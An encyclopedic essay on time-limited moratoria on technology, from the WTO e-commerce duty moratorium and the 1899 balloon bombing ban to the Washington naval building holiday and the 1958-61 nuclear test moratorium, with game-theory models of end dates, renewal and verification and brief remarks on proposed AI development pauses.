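# Time-limited pauses and moratoria on technology, and what happens when they expire

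## What a time-limited halt is, and why parties set end dates

A moratorium, or pause, is a halt to some activity that the parties intend to be temporary. Governments, scientists and companies have all paused work on a technology. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 and did not start again for almost three years. In 1974 molecular biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together from different organisms). Some halts ended on schedule and the activity resumed, while others outlasted their terms or gave way to permanent rules. The outcome depends largely on events that the parties could not have provided for, but also on how they agree at the outset that the halt will end.

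### The parts of a halt

A moratorium halts a particular activity but not related ones. A state under a nuclear test ban may still design and build bombs, and a company under a pause in training large AI models may still sell the models it has. A moratorium also applies only to its parties, and a capable actor that stays outside is called a holdout. The end term specifies what will end the moratorium, and expiry is the moment it ends by its own terms. The default rule determines whether the halt lapses or continues if the deadline comes and nobody acts.

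The rule for what happens to a halt when parties can't agree on renewing it can decide the outcome. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software and audiovisual content, and they renewed the promise regularly for 28 years. The halt applies to a tax rather than a technology, but few moratoria have been renewed so many times. Each renewal needed consensus. At a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, most members wanted another. The office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 on which 164 members had agreed. The moratorium expired on 30 March, for the first time since its introduction, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé*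 (2026). If the American account is right, two objectors were enough to end the moratorium because it lapsed by default. If it had continued by default, they would have needed every other member's consent to end it.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos points out in *The Continent of International Law* that a treaty with no clause on ending it runs indefinitely, and that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes against any right to withdraw from it. States therefore add a finite term on purpose.

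The remaining part is verification, which is how parties check whether the others are keeping to the halt. It ranges from self-reporting to inspection by an outside body. In Koremenos's random sample of treaties, just over half contain any monitoring provisions. Intergovernmental organisations have a role in monitoring 63 percent of disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

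### End terms and outcomes

The simplest end term is a fixed date, as in the 1899 balloon ban, which ran for five years. When states renewed that ban in 1907, they tied it to an event instead, the close of a third peace conference, which never met. Such an event ends the halt even if no one has learned anything about the activity in the meantime. A more demanding term is a lifting condition, a stated fact or decision that must come about before the activity may resume. The biologists of 1974 asked their colleagues to wait until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. Someone then has to judge whether the condition holds, and the parties may well disagree if they have not named a judge. The parties can also put the decision off to a review conference. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not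 to acquire them, and the members were to meet 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide how much longer it would run.

The WTO case contains three of the four possible outcomes of a time-limited halt. Members renewed the halt repeatedly before it lapsed. A group of members also concluded a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce in 2024, which includes a standing prohibition on the duties, as Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* describes. For that group the result is conversion, the replacement of a temporary halt by a standing rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a fuller example of conversion, since its members made it permanent in 1995.

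The fourth outcome is informal observance, in which parties keep to limits that are not legally in force. The United States and the Soviet Union for years observed the limits on strategic arms in the SALT II treaty, which the United States never ratified. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counts practice under unratified treaties among the informal ways states adjust their obligations.

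When a halt lapses, the activity does not necessarily resume. Some months after Yaoundé, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) still called it unlikely that countries would start charging the duties immediately, because collecting them is hard in practice.

### End dates as insurance

The leading explanation for end dates, from Koremenos, is that they act as insurance. States sign an agreement based on what they know at the time, but prices, technologies and governments then change in ways they cannot control. An agreement that suited everyone at the start may come to favour one side heavily, and a state that foresees this may refuse to sign one with no end date. A finite term limits the risk to a few bad years before the terms reopen.

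Koremenos (2005), *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, derives three hypotheses from a formal version of this argument. States are expected to use finite terms more when they are more uncertain about future benefits, more when they are more averse to risk, and less when the burden of using such terms, chiefly renegotiation, is greater.

For example, suppose two states sign an agreement worth 10 a year in total and split it evenly. With probability *p*, a shock later changes the split to 12 and −2, and either state may be the loser. Each still expects 5 on average, so only a risk-averse state would pay for the chance to renegotiate. The variance of its yearly gain is 49*p*, and by the standard approximation it would give up about ½ × *r* × 49*p* a year to avoid the gamble, where *r* measures its aversion to risk. If an end date lets the parties restore the even split, but renegotiating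 costs *c* a year, the end date is worth having when *c* is below 24.5*rp*. Greater uncertainty or risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for an end date, while higher negotiation costs weaken it.

The loser in this example can also break the agreement and take 0 instead of −2, in which case the winner loses its 12 too. This is why Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, argues that a finite term can make a commitment more credible, because uncertainty is a major source of reneging and states have less reason to renege on an agreement designed to accommodate it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models parties that begin unsure how the agreement will divide the gains, find out by living under it, and renegotiate with that knowledge.

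Koremenos tested the theory on a random sample of economic, environmental, human rights and security agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published register of treaties. One group of coders recorded each agreement's provisions, and another judged what problems the states had faced, so that no one could infer the uncertainty from the end date. The second group rated uncertainty as high if shocks could substantially shift the distribution of gains over time, or if the parties had little idea how the agreement would work in practice. Koremenos reports strong support for the hypotheses.

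The descriptive figures are consistent with this. Koremenos's 2009 working paper, *The Continent of International Law*, found this kind of uncertainty behind 66 percent of the 145 agreements in an early version of the sample. The share was 80 percent in economics, 68 in security, 48 in environment and 43 in human rights. In the later book of the same title, over 80 percent of economic agreements have a finite term, compared with just over half of environmental ones. Finite terms are more common than indefinite ones across the full sample of 234 agreements, concluded between 1925 and 2004.

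The study shows that end dates are ordinary in agreements between states, and that states seem to choose them for reasons rather than by habit. But it is limited as evidence about halts on technology, because its sample contains only formal agreements between states. It excludes voluntary pauses by scientists, suspensions by a single company, and moratoria that one government declares alone. The coders also worked from the texts of agreements, which show how states designed them but not whether states kept them.

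The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set quotas on what each country could export, is one example of why parties set end dates. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, but African producers, whose output was growing fast, opposed this. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that the dispute over quota shares would have been intractable without a finite term. Each side could accept the 1962 shares for a few years. The parties then changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and between the first agreement and the last, Brazil's share of the total quota fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. The United States, which joined to steady friendly Latin American economies during the Cold War, would probably not have signed for an indefinite period. The arrangement ended once coffee prices had recovered, those economies had diversified and the Cold War was over.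 Koremenos objects to researchers who count such an ending as a failure, and compares it to a patient's hospital visits ending because the leg has healed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed a similar logic with much higher stakes. The first American draft, in 1965, set an indefinite duration, and the Soviet draft of 1967 set an unlimited one. American officials at first assumed, wrongly, that regular review conferences would satisfy anyone who objected. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, a history of the treaty's extension, America's European allies expressly demanded the 25-year term because they worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies. They were giving up a weapon without knowing what the world would look like in two decades, and they wanted a set date to reconsider the treaty.

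### Quicker talks at the start, harder talks at the end

An end date may also make the original deal easier to reach. The reasoning goes back to Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), which splits cooperation into two phases, with states first bargaining over a deal and then enforcing it on one another. When states care a lot about the future, enforcement becomes easier because a cheat has more to lose. But bargaining becomes harder, because each side will live with the terms for a long time and has reason to hold out for better ones.

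If that is right, agreements with shorter terms should take less time to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) tested this in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, using a random sample of agreements across several fields. They found that bargaining took twice as long for agreements without a finite term as for agreements with one. They describe a trade-off between a quicker deal and a potentially more durable one. But states choose whether to set an end date, so the end date may not explain the whole difference. A contentious subject might both prolong the talks and make states want a lasting settlement.

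For a halt on a fast-moving technology, reaching agreement quickly could well outweigh the drawbacks of a time limit. But the bargaining avoided at the start may only be postponed until the renewal date. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) describes the deadline effect, the well-documented tendency of negotiators to settle at the last possible minute, and shows that it arises naturally when each side is optimistic about its future bargaining power. Leaving a settlement to the last minute can easily result in no settlement. *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the talks in Yaoundé broke down over how long the extension should be, and that after four days the chair explained, "we ran out of time".

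### The last-round problem

An older worry about end dates is that if everyone knows when the restraint will end, a party may see no reason to hold back as the deadline approaches.

The usual way to make this precise is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two parties have agreed to a halt, and in each round, say a year, each keeps it or breaks it. If both keep it, each gets *R* = 3. If both break it, each gets *P* = 1. If only one breaks it, that party gets *T* = 5 and the other gets *S* = 0. In a single round, breaking the halt is better whatever the other party does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore break it and get 1, although both could have had 3.

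Repetition can change this. Suppose each party follows a grim trigger: it keeps the halt until the other side breaks it, and from then on it breaks the halt in every round. Let *w* be the continuation weight, meaning how much a payoff in the next round counts today. It is the discount factor (how much a party values next year relative to this one) multiplied by the chance that there will be a next round at all. A party that keeps the halt throughout expects

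3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

A party that breaks the halt now gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the halt is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which gives *w* ≥ 0.5, so each round has to count for at least half as much as the one before it. In general the threshold is (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), here (5 − 3)/(5 − 1).

Suppose the halt comes up for renewal after every round, and the discount factor is 0.9. The chance of renewal must then be at least 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The totals below, for several values, leave out whatever the parties receive after a lapse, which is the same in both columns.

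| Chance of renewal each round | Continuation weight | Value of keeping the halt | Value of breaking it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 30.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 15.8 | 9.3 |
| 0.56 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The bottom row is the known final round. The chance of renewal is zero, so the continuation weight is zero, and a party gets 5 for breaking the halt and 3 for keeping to it. In a five-year halt that will certainly end, both parties break it in year five regardless of what came before. Good behaviour in year four therefore brings no benefit in year five, so both break it in year four as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year and, taken literally, implies that both parties would break any halt with a firm and final end date on the first day.

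The halt can hold if there is a real prospect of renewal, and the chance need not be very good if the terms are long. Suppose each renewal brings five more years instead of one. The temptation to break the halt is greatest in the last year of a term, when doing so gains 2 immediately but forfeits 2 in every year of the next term, and of any after that. With the same discount factor, a renewal chance of about 0.23 is enough to keep both sides from breaking it. Very short terms, though they look cautious, create more last rounds and require a higher chance of renewal at each one.

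### What the model leaves out

Both parties in this game see immediately what the other has done. In practice a breach may go unnoticed for years, and the result is sensitive to that delay. If detection takes *m* rounds, the cheating party collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes *w*^*m* ≥ 0.5. A delay of two rounds raises the necessary chance of yearly renewal from 0.56 to about 0.79, and a delay of three raises it to 0.88. At seven rounds even certain renewal is not enough. Koremenos likewise argues that monitoring lets states respond in kind even if the agreement provides no formal punishment.

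Unlike the parties in the model, states also rarely stop dealing with each other when a treaty expires. They can make another finite agreement, as the coffee exporters did, punish a breach through trade or alliances, or keep observing the old limits informally. The true last round is the last one in which the parties can still reward or hurt each other, which may come decades after the legal end date, if it comes at all.

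Not every halt is a prisoner's dilemma. Parties have an incentive to defect only if *T*, the payoff from breaking the halt while others keep it, is larger than *R*, the payoff when everyone keeps it. When breaking the halt would gain them little, as with a moratorium on customs duties that are difficult to collect, letting it lapse may change almost nothing.

The payoffs in the game are also fixed and known, whereas Koremenos's theory is about uncertain payoffs. In the game, an end date can only do harm. When the parties are unsure what restraint will be worth in ten years, an end date may persuade them to accept restraint in the first place, and stop a party that loses from a later shock from walking out. The game also treats the chance of renewal as given, but the parties determine it through bargaining and their choice of default rule. Renewal by consensus gives every member a veto, while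 a halt that continues unless the parties vote to end it can keep the chance of another round close to one.

For some technologies, the game's most serious omission is the possibility of winning outright. In the game, a party that breaks the halt gains 5 once, and then the other side starts punishing it. But a breakout, a rapid move from compliance to the forbidden capability, might give that party a lead so large that the other side can never punish it. Deterrence then depends on the response window, the time a party has to answer another's breakout before it becomes decisive. Some proposals for ending an AI pause model that window directly.

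## The balloon bombing ban and the naval building holiday, 1899–1936

The First Hague Peace Conference met in 1899, at Russia's invitation, to discuss limits on armaments. Russia's programme included a ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons, a weapon that hardly existed. In 1849 the Austrians sent small bomb-carrying balloons against Venice, and by most accounts the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, found no trace of even experimental balloon bombing after the 1850s.

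A sub-commission first voted for a ban on balloon bombing with no end date, as Russia wanted. William Crozier, an American army captain, objected that the delegates were "without experience in the use of arms whose employment we propose to prohibit forever", and the full commission accepted his amendment for a five-year term. The Russian delegate asked for at least ten years, then gave way to make the vote unanimous. Higgins, in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, says Crozier fought for a permanent ban, but the conference proceedings that Royse cites show that he opposed one.

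Crozier's case for a short term rested on accuracy. A free balloon drifts with the wind, so its bombs might fall on anyone. A steerable balloon might decide a battle while confining the damage to important places, and Crozier did not want to give up that possibility in advance. Koremenos's treaty-makers use a finite term to learn how an agreement divides the gains, whereas the delegates at The Hague wanted to learn whether they were giving anything up at all. Royse argues that the great powers agreed because no likely progress in five years could change their relative strength, though several of them did expect progress soon afterwards. The French army had flown a steerable airship in 1884, Count Zeppelin was building his first, and the US Army had allotted $50,000 to Samuel Langley's flying machine. All this work continued because the declaration banned only use in war.

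The text set a five-year term but did not specify when it began. Royse dates the ban's expiry to 1904, five years after signature. In the depositary's list, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, the term runs from the first ratifications and ends on 4 September 1905. By that count, the ban covered nearly all of the Russo-Japanese War, which began in February 1904 and ended with a peace treaty signed on 5 September 1905. Russia and Japan were both parties to the ban, and neither bombed from the air. But they had only free balloons, which would almost certainly have been captured if they had crossed enemy lines, so the war is poor evidence that the ban restrained anyone.

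### A renewal without a date

Nobody renewed the ban before it expired, and the Second Hague Conference didn't open until June 1907, almost two years later. By then France and Germany had working military airships, and the French had tested bombing in 1905. Russia, which had proposed the original ban, now argued that bombs from the air would do little more harm than modern artillery, and asked only for a rule protecting undefended towns.

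Belgium proposed renewing the ban for another five years. Royse explains the positions largely by air strength: France, Germany, Italy and Russia led in airships and wanted to regulate bombing, while Britain had few airships and a navy that could not stop them. Sir Edward Fry, the British delegate, moved that the ban instead last until the end of a third peace conference. That wording would have prevented another gap like the one after 1905, because the ban could not lapse before governments met to discuss it. The conference passed both versions, Fry's by 28 votes to 8 and the five-year one by 29 to 8, and the final declaration used Fry's.

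The delegates expected the third conference to meet roughly eight years after the second, the same interval that separated the first two according to Scott (1915), *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907*. The First World War broke out before then, and the conference never met. The ban, which was meant to last until about 1915, therefore has no end date. The 1907 declaration is formally still in force, according to a Red Cross note reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*.

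The 1907 declaration has had almost no effect, because the states most able to bomb stayed out. Higgins counts 27 signatures from the 44 states at the conference, with France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia missing. Japan's delegate saw no advantage in a pledge to some powers when others would force Japan to keep studying the weapon. Austria-Hungary signed but never ratified, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) shows, which left Britain and the United States as the only great powers bound. Even in a war between parties, the ban stopped binding them as soon as a non-party joined either side, according to the official British text, the UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910).

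Bombing from aeroplanes began on 1 November 1911, four years after the declaration's renewal, when an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, threw small bombs by hand at Ottoman positions near Tripoli. Italy had not signed the declaration, and the Ottoman Empire had not ratified it. German airships bombed Liège in August 1914 and London in 1915. Ethiopia joined the declaration in August 1935. Two months later Italy, which still had not joined, invaded and bombed Ethiopia.

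The 1907 conference made part of the ban permanent by adding the words "by whatever means" to the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, which extended that rule to aircraft. The rule was much narrower than the ban, and it did not settle what counted as undefended.

Royse concluded from this history that no power had ever voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The naval agreements of the 1920s are a better test of that view, because the battleship was the most powerful weapon of its day.

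### The battleship holiday

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. The treaty combined lasting limits on fleets with a temporary halt to building (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The signatories abandoned their programmes for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and agreed to lay down no new ones before 12 November 1931, except that Britain could build two ships, and France and Italy could start replacements in 1927, 1929 and 1931.

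The treaty also capped the total tonnage of replacement capital ships at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan's fleet would thus be 60 percent the size of the American one. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to freeze their fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands.

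Each power had to tell the others when it laid a keel, how large the ship would be and when it was complete, but nobody could inspect the ships to verify these reports. Self-reporting suited the halt fairly well, since a battleship takes years to build in a large shipyard and is hard to hide, but its exact weight is much easier to misstate. Italy announced the *Littorio*, begun in 1934, at 35,000 tons and built it at over 40,000.

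The treaty was to remain in force until at least 31 December 1936. It would end then if a party had given notice two years earlier; otherwise it would continue until two years after a party gave notice. The treaty therefore continued by default, but any one party could end it for all five powers by giving notice, and needed no reason to do so.

In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the powers extended the building holiday by agreeing not to use their rights to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. Unlike the Washington limits, this extension had a fixed end. A copy at the National Library of New Zealand shows that nearly all of the London treaty would expire on 31 December 1936, and that the parties were to meet in 1935 to draft a successor. So even if no one had given notice,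 battleship building would have resumed in 1937, though within the Washington tonnage limits.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest date it allowed. Time reported that the whole world had long expected it. At the London conference that followed, Japan demanded a fleet limit equal to those of Britain and the United States, and walked out in January 1936 when they refused.

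During the holiday, between the end of 1921 and 1937, neither the United States nor Japan laid down a battleship, and Britain laid down only the two that the Washington treaty allowed. Some of the competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty capped at 10,000 tons each but did not limit in number. The powers built many of them until the 1930 treaty limited the number too. The Washington treaty also let the powers turn unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, the type of ship that displaced the battleship in the Second World War.

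### Drawings before keels

Neither treaty restricted design. In October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice, its naval staff asked for plans for a battleship with 18-inch guns. The designers worked through about two dozen versions and settled on a final plan in March 1937. The *Yamato* was laid down in November 1937, 37 months after the first request. It displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. If Japan had waited for the treaty to expire before starting the design, the same schedule would have delayed construction by more than two years, to early 1940.

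Other navies prepared too, but they did not all wait for the end date.

| Navy | Ship | Start of construction | Largest guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | *Littorio* | October 1934 | 15-inch |
| France | *Richelieu* | October 1935 | 15-inch |
| Germany (not a party) | *Bismarck* | July 1936 | 15-inch |
| Britain | *King George V* | 1 January 1937 | 14-inch |
| United States | *North Carolina* | October 1937 | 16-inch |
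| Japan | *Yamato* | November 1937 | 18.1-inch |

Britain laid down the *King George V* and a sister ship on the first day after the building holiday expired, having ordered them the previous July. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who are confident a fixed-term halt on AI development will not be renewed can likewise use its last years to prepare. Governments had also prepared during the balloon ban, testing airships while they were bound not to bomb from them. Both agreements banned a visible step, dropping a bomb or laying a keel, but not the work leading up to it. Banning that work would have required the parties to police laboratories and drawing offices, which neither agreement attempted.

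The two years' notice gave Japan time to design the *Yamato*, but it also warned Britain and the United States that the limits were ending and gave them time to prepare their own ships. They had to prepare without knowing what Japan was building, because its duty to report new ships expired with the treaty. Britain, the United States and France had signed a successor treaty in March 1936, which was to run until the end of 1942, according to another copy at the National Library of New Zealand. It kept limits on individual ships, as NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows, but dropped the ratios between fleets. In February 1938 the three countries asked Japan whether it was building ships over 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say, and that June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

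### Did the end date cause the race?

The timing suggests that the end date may have encouraged the return to building. Everyone knew when the limits might end, the largest navies had plans ready, and construction began within a year, roughly as the last-round problem predicts. The date also gave opponents of the treaty something to organise around. Japanese officers campaigned for years on a coming "crisis of 1935–36". Finke notes that any fixed limit carries a similar danger, because interested groups can use its end to coordinate pressure over renewal.

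But some of the building in 1937 was overdue replacement. The Washington treaty allowed navies to replace capital ships after twenty years, and most of Britain's dated from 1914 to 1917. Britain would very likely have laid down new battleships that January even if Japan had stayed in the treaty system. Because the fifteen-year holiday delayed replacements, a burst of construction would have followed whenever it ended.

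Politics, more than the end date, may have ended the Washington limits, which would have continued past 1936 if Japan had done nothing. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the 60 percent ratio since 1922, and the 1930 treaty set off a political crisis in Japan in which a nationalist shot the prime minister. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. A treaty with no end date would probably not have restrained such a government for long. The end date mattered even less in Europe. France had signed the 1930 extension but began building the battleship *Richelieu* fourteen months before it ran out, because Germany and Italy were building battleships.

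The political explanation is the stronger one for why the limits ended, but it explains the timing less well. Japan broke with the League and fought in China while still observing the battleship limits, and it left the treaty lawfully when it could. That fits Koremenos's argument that states have less reason to break an agreement that lets them leave. The evidence is imperfect, because the *Yamato* was still being designed when the treaty expired, and Japan lost little by waiting.

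The treaty's exit clause probably did more damage than its expiry date. Japan's notice released all five powers, not just Japan, and ended the fortification freeze and the exchange of information along with the tonnage limits. If the treaty had let one party leave while the rest stayed bound, Britain, the United States and France would not have had to negotiate a replacement from scratch, although they might well have left too once Japan was building freely.

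## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a signed agreement, unlike the naval powers, whose treaty had an end date and required two years' notice. Each government announced its own halt and set its own terms, which it changed over time. The arrangement lasted almost three years, including twenty months after the American halt had formally expired, and ended in September 1961 with less than two days' warning.

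Testing had become unpopular because of fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion in the open air. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The largest American test, in 1954, released as much energy as 15 million tons of high explosive (15 megatons) and showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted a halt, partly to improve the country's image. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead.

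### Different terms in Moscow and Washington

The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt. On 31 March 1958, just after it had finished a test series and shortly before an American one was due to start, its legislature decreed a halt with no end date but left the government free to resume testing if the other nuclear powers continued. Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958) that the promise came in bold headlines and the exception in small type. The United States went ahead with its series, and by late August Khrushchev was arguing that Western tests had released the Soviet Union from its promise.

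That summer, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to assess whether a test ban could be policed. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (equivalent to a thousand tons of high explosive), and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) offered a one-year halt from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union tested in the meantime. Under the treaty itself, the United States would suspend tests one year at a time, provided it found at the start of each year that an inspection system was working and that talks on wider arms control were making satisfactory progress. This reverses a lifting condition, because the requirements had to be met for the halt to continue rather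 than for it to end.

Khrushchev thought a one-year halt was meaningless. In an interview that the Soviet diplomat Arkadev sent to the United Nations (*Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*, 1958), he said that one year was "precisely the time required for preparing the next series of tests". This is a good objection to any short pause. A country that needs a year to prepare its next tests can stop testing for a year without falling behind schedule, as long as the pause permits preparation. Khrushchev wanted a permanent ban, and proposed to negotiate it in two or three weeks.

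All three countries carried out more tests in September and October, before negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The United States and Britain stopped testing that day. But the Soviet foreign ministry had just claimed the right to continue until the Soviet Union had matched the number of Western tests since March, and Soviet crews exploded two small devices on 1 and 3 November. In their history of the negotiations, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Jacobson and Stein interpret these tests mainly as a warning that Moscow would not be bound by a date the West had picked. A week into the halt, Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation, but that it would keep up the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped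 testing too.

### Expiry without resumption

By August 1959 the talks had stalled, and the one-year moratorium was due to expire at the end of October. Eisenhower extended it by two months, to 31 December, over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. TIME reported that he did so because the talks were in recess until 12 October, which left too little time to achieve anything before the original deadline. Britain promised not to test as long as useful discussions continued in Geneva.

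The Soviet government replied on 28 August with a pledge not to resume nuclear explosions unless the Western powers did, according to *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. According to TIME, this meant the United States had to either take the blame for resuming first or accept a halt without inspection.

Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), issued on 29 December, confirmed that the moratorium would expire on 31 December. The United States considered itself free to resume testing. Eisenhower said it would announce its intention to do so in advance, but did not specify how far in advance. Weapons research would continue, including "laboratory-type experimentation".

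The date passed and neither side tested. The repeated game introduced earlier implies otherwise, since a party that breaks a halt in a known final round gets 5 instead of 3. But suppose that whoever tests first also suffers a penalty *k*, in condemnation at home and abroad, and that a party that follows does not. Breaking the halt first is then worth 5 − *k*. If *k* is more than 2, each party does better by waiting, even in the final round, as long as it expects the other to wait too. Such a halt can still end very quickly, because once one side has tested, the other gets 1 for following and 0 for holding back. A government with reasons to test will also hope that its rival goes first.

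The CIA judged in *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) that in early 1961 Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to resume testing soon, take the blame and leave them free to test. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, urged President John F. Kennedy to resume testing if sixty days of negotiation produced no agreement, and in July a Gallup poll found more than two-to-one support for resuming unilaterally. Kennedy held off, partly because a conference of non-aligned countries was about to meet in Belgrade and the UN General Assembly soon afterwards. Stevenson (1961) recalled in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)* that India had already declared that whichever state resumed testing would be primarily responsible for the consequences.

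### What instruments could detect

An atmospheric explosion produces sound waves, an electromagnetic pulse and debris that aircraft can collect, while a deep underground explosion may produce only a tremor. According to another TIME report, the last American test before the halt, an underground shot about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, showed that a country could conduct an important test without telltale fallout. Seismographs would still register a shot that size, but someone would have to distinguish it from an earthquake, which was much harder for smaller shots.

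In January 1959 the United States announced new data from its underground tests indicating that many more small earthquakes would be indistinguishable from explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet delegation, which had accepted the experts' report as the basis for the talks, refused to reopen it. The American figures were wrong because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and the work was so secret that the mistake took several years to find. Burr and Montford's account is uncomfortable reading for anyone designing verification, because a classified error by one party did lasting damage to a technical agreement that both had accepted.

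Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, said that a tester could muffle an explosion so that less of its energy reached the surrounding rock. Seismographs alone could not settle whether a suspicious tremor was a test, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the site. In May 1961 it proposed allowing 12 inspections a year in the Soviet Union if instruments located up to 60 tremors above a certain size, and one more for every five additional tremors, up to a maximum of 20 inspections. This would have sampled about a fifth of the tremors. Khrushchev told Kennedy that more than three inspections a year would be espionage.

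The gap between 3 and 20 inspections mattered more for a series of secret tests than for a single one. Suppose instruments locate 100 suspicious tremors in a year, and inspectors choose which to visit at random and always recognise a test site. If one tremor is a secret test, 20 inspections have a 20 percent chance of finding it, and 3 have a 3 percent chance. If ten are secret tests, 20 inspections have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, and 3 have about a 27 percent chance. Some American officials were content with a chance of detection that would deter cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system.

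Neither system existed during the moratorium. The Western plan called for around 10,000 staff at the monitoring posts, more than twice the size of the UN Secretariat. Instead, each side monitored the other from a distance with its own instruments. Critics called this an "uncontrolled moratorium", a phrase used in the State Department's summary of an October 1961 letter in which Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another one. In August 1961 a panel of scientists under Wolfgang Panofsky told Kennedy that the Soviet Union could have tested in secret, that there was no evidence either way, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume testing. Jacobson and Stein found no public evidence of secret Soviet tests, though instruments had recorded some suspicious signals.

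### American experiments below the threshold

*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes a safety problem that the United States kept secret. In June 1959, two designers at the laboratory found that several weapons might not be "one-point safe". If an accident set off the high explosive at a single point, the weapon might produce a nuclear explosion. The problem affected four systems that had entered service in 1958, and the laboratory would normally have studied it with nuclear tests.

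Instead, it proposed setting off the high explosive in assemblies with too little plutonium or uranium for a nuclear explosion. The scientists would start with too little for any chain reaction, then add more in small steps until a slight one appeared. Eisenhower approved the experiments, and Los Alamos received the message on the last day of the moratorium, together with a ruling that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". Los Alamos carried out 35 between January 1960 and 1961, and Livermore did a smaller number in Nevada. The most energetic one at Los Alamos released as much fission energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive, less than one 20-millionth of the energy of the five-kiloton explosions that the Geneva experts had hoped to detect underground.

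Whether these experiments were nuclear tests depends on the definition of a test, and no one had agreed on a definition. Thorn and Westervelt suggest counting a device as a nuclear explosion only if it releases at least about as much fission energy as the energy from an equal weight of high explosive, which would exclude the experiments. A stricter definition could count any release of fission energy. Officials drafted an announcement in case the secret came out, but the experiments went almost unnoticed outside Los Alamos until Eisenhower's science adviser published a memoir in 1976. If the Soviet government had known about them, it would have had a better argument for claiming to be released from its pledge than the ones it used in 1961.

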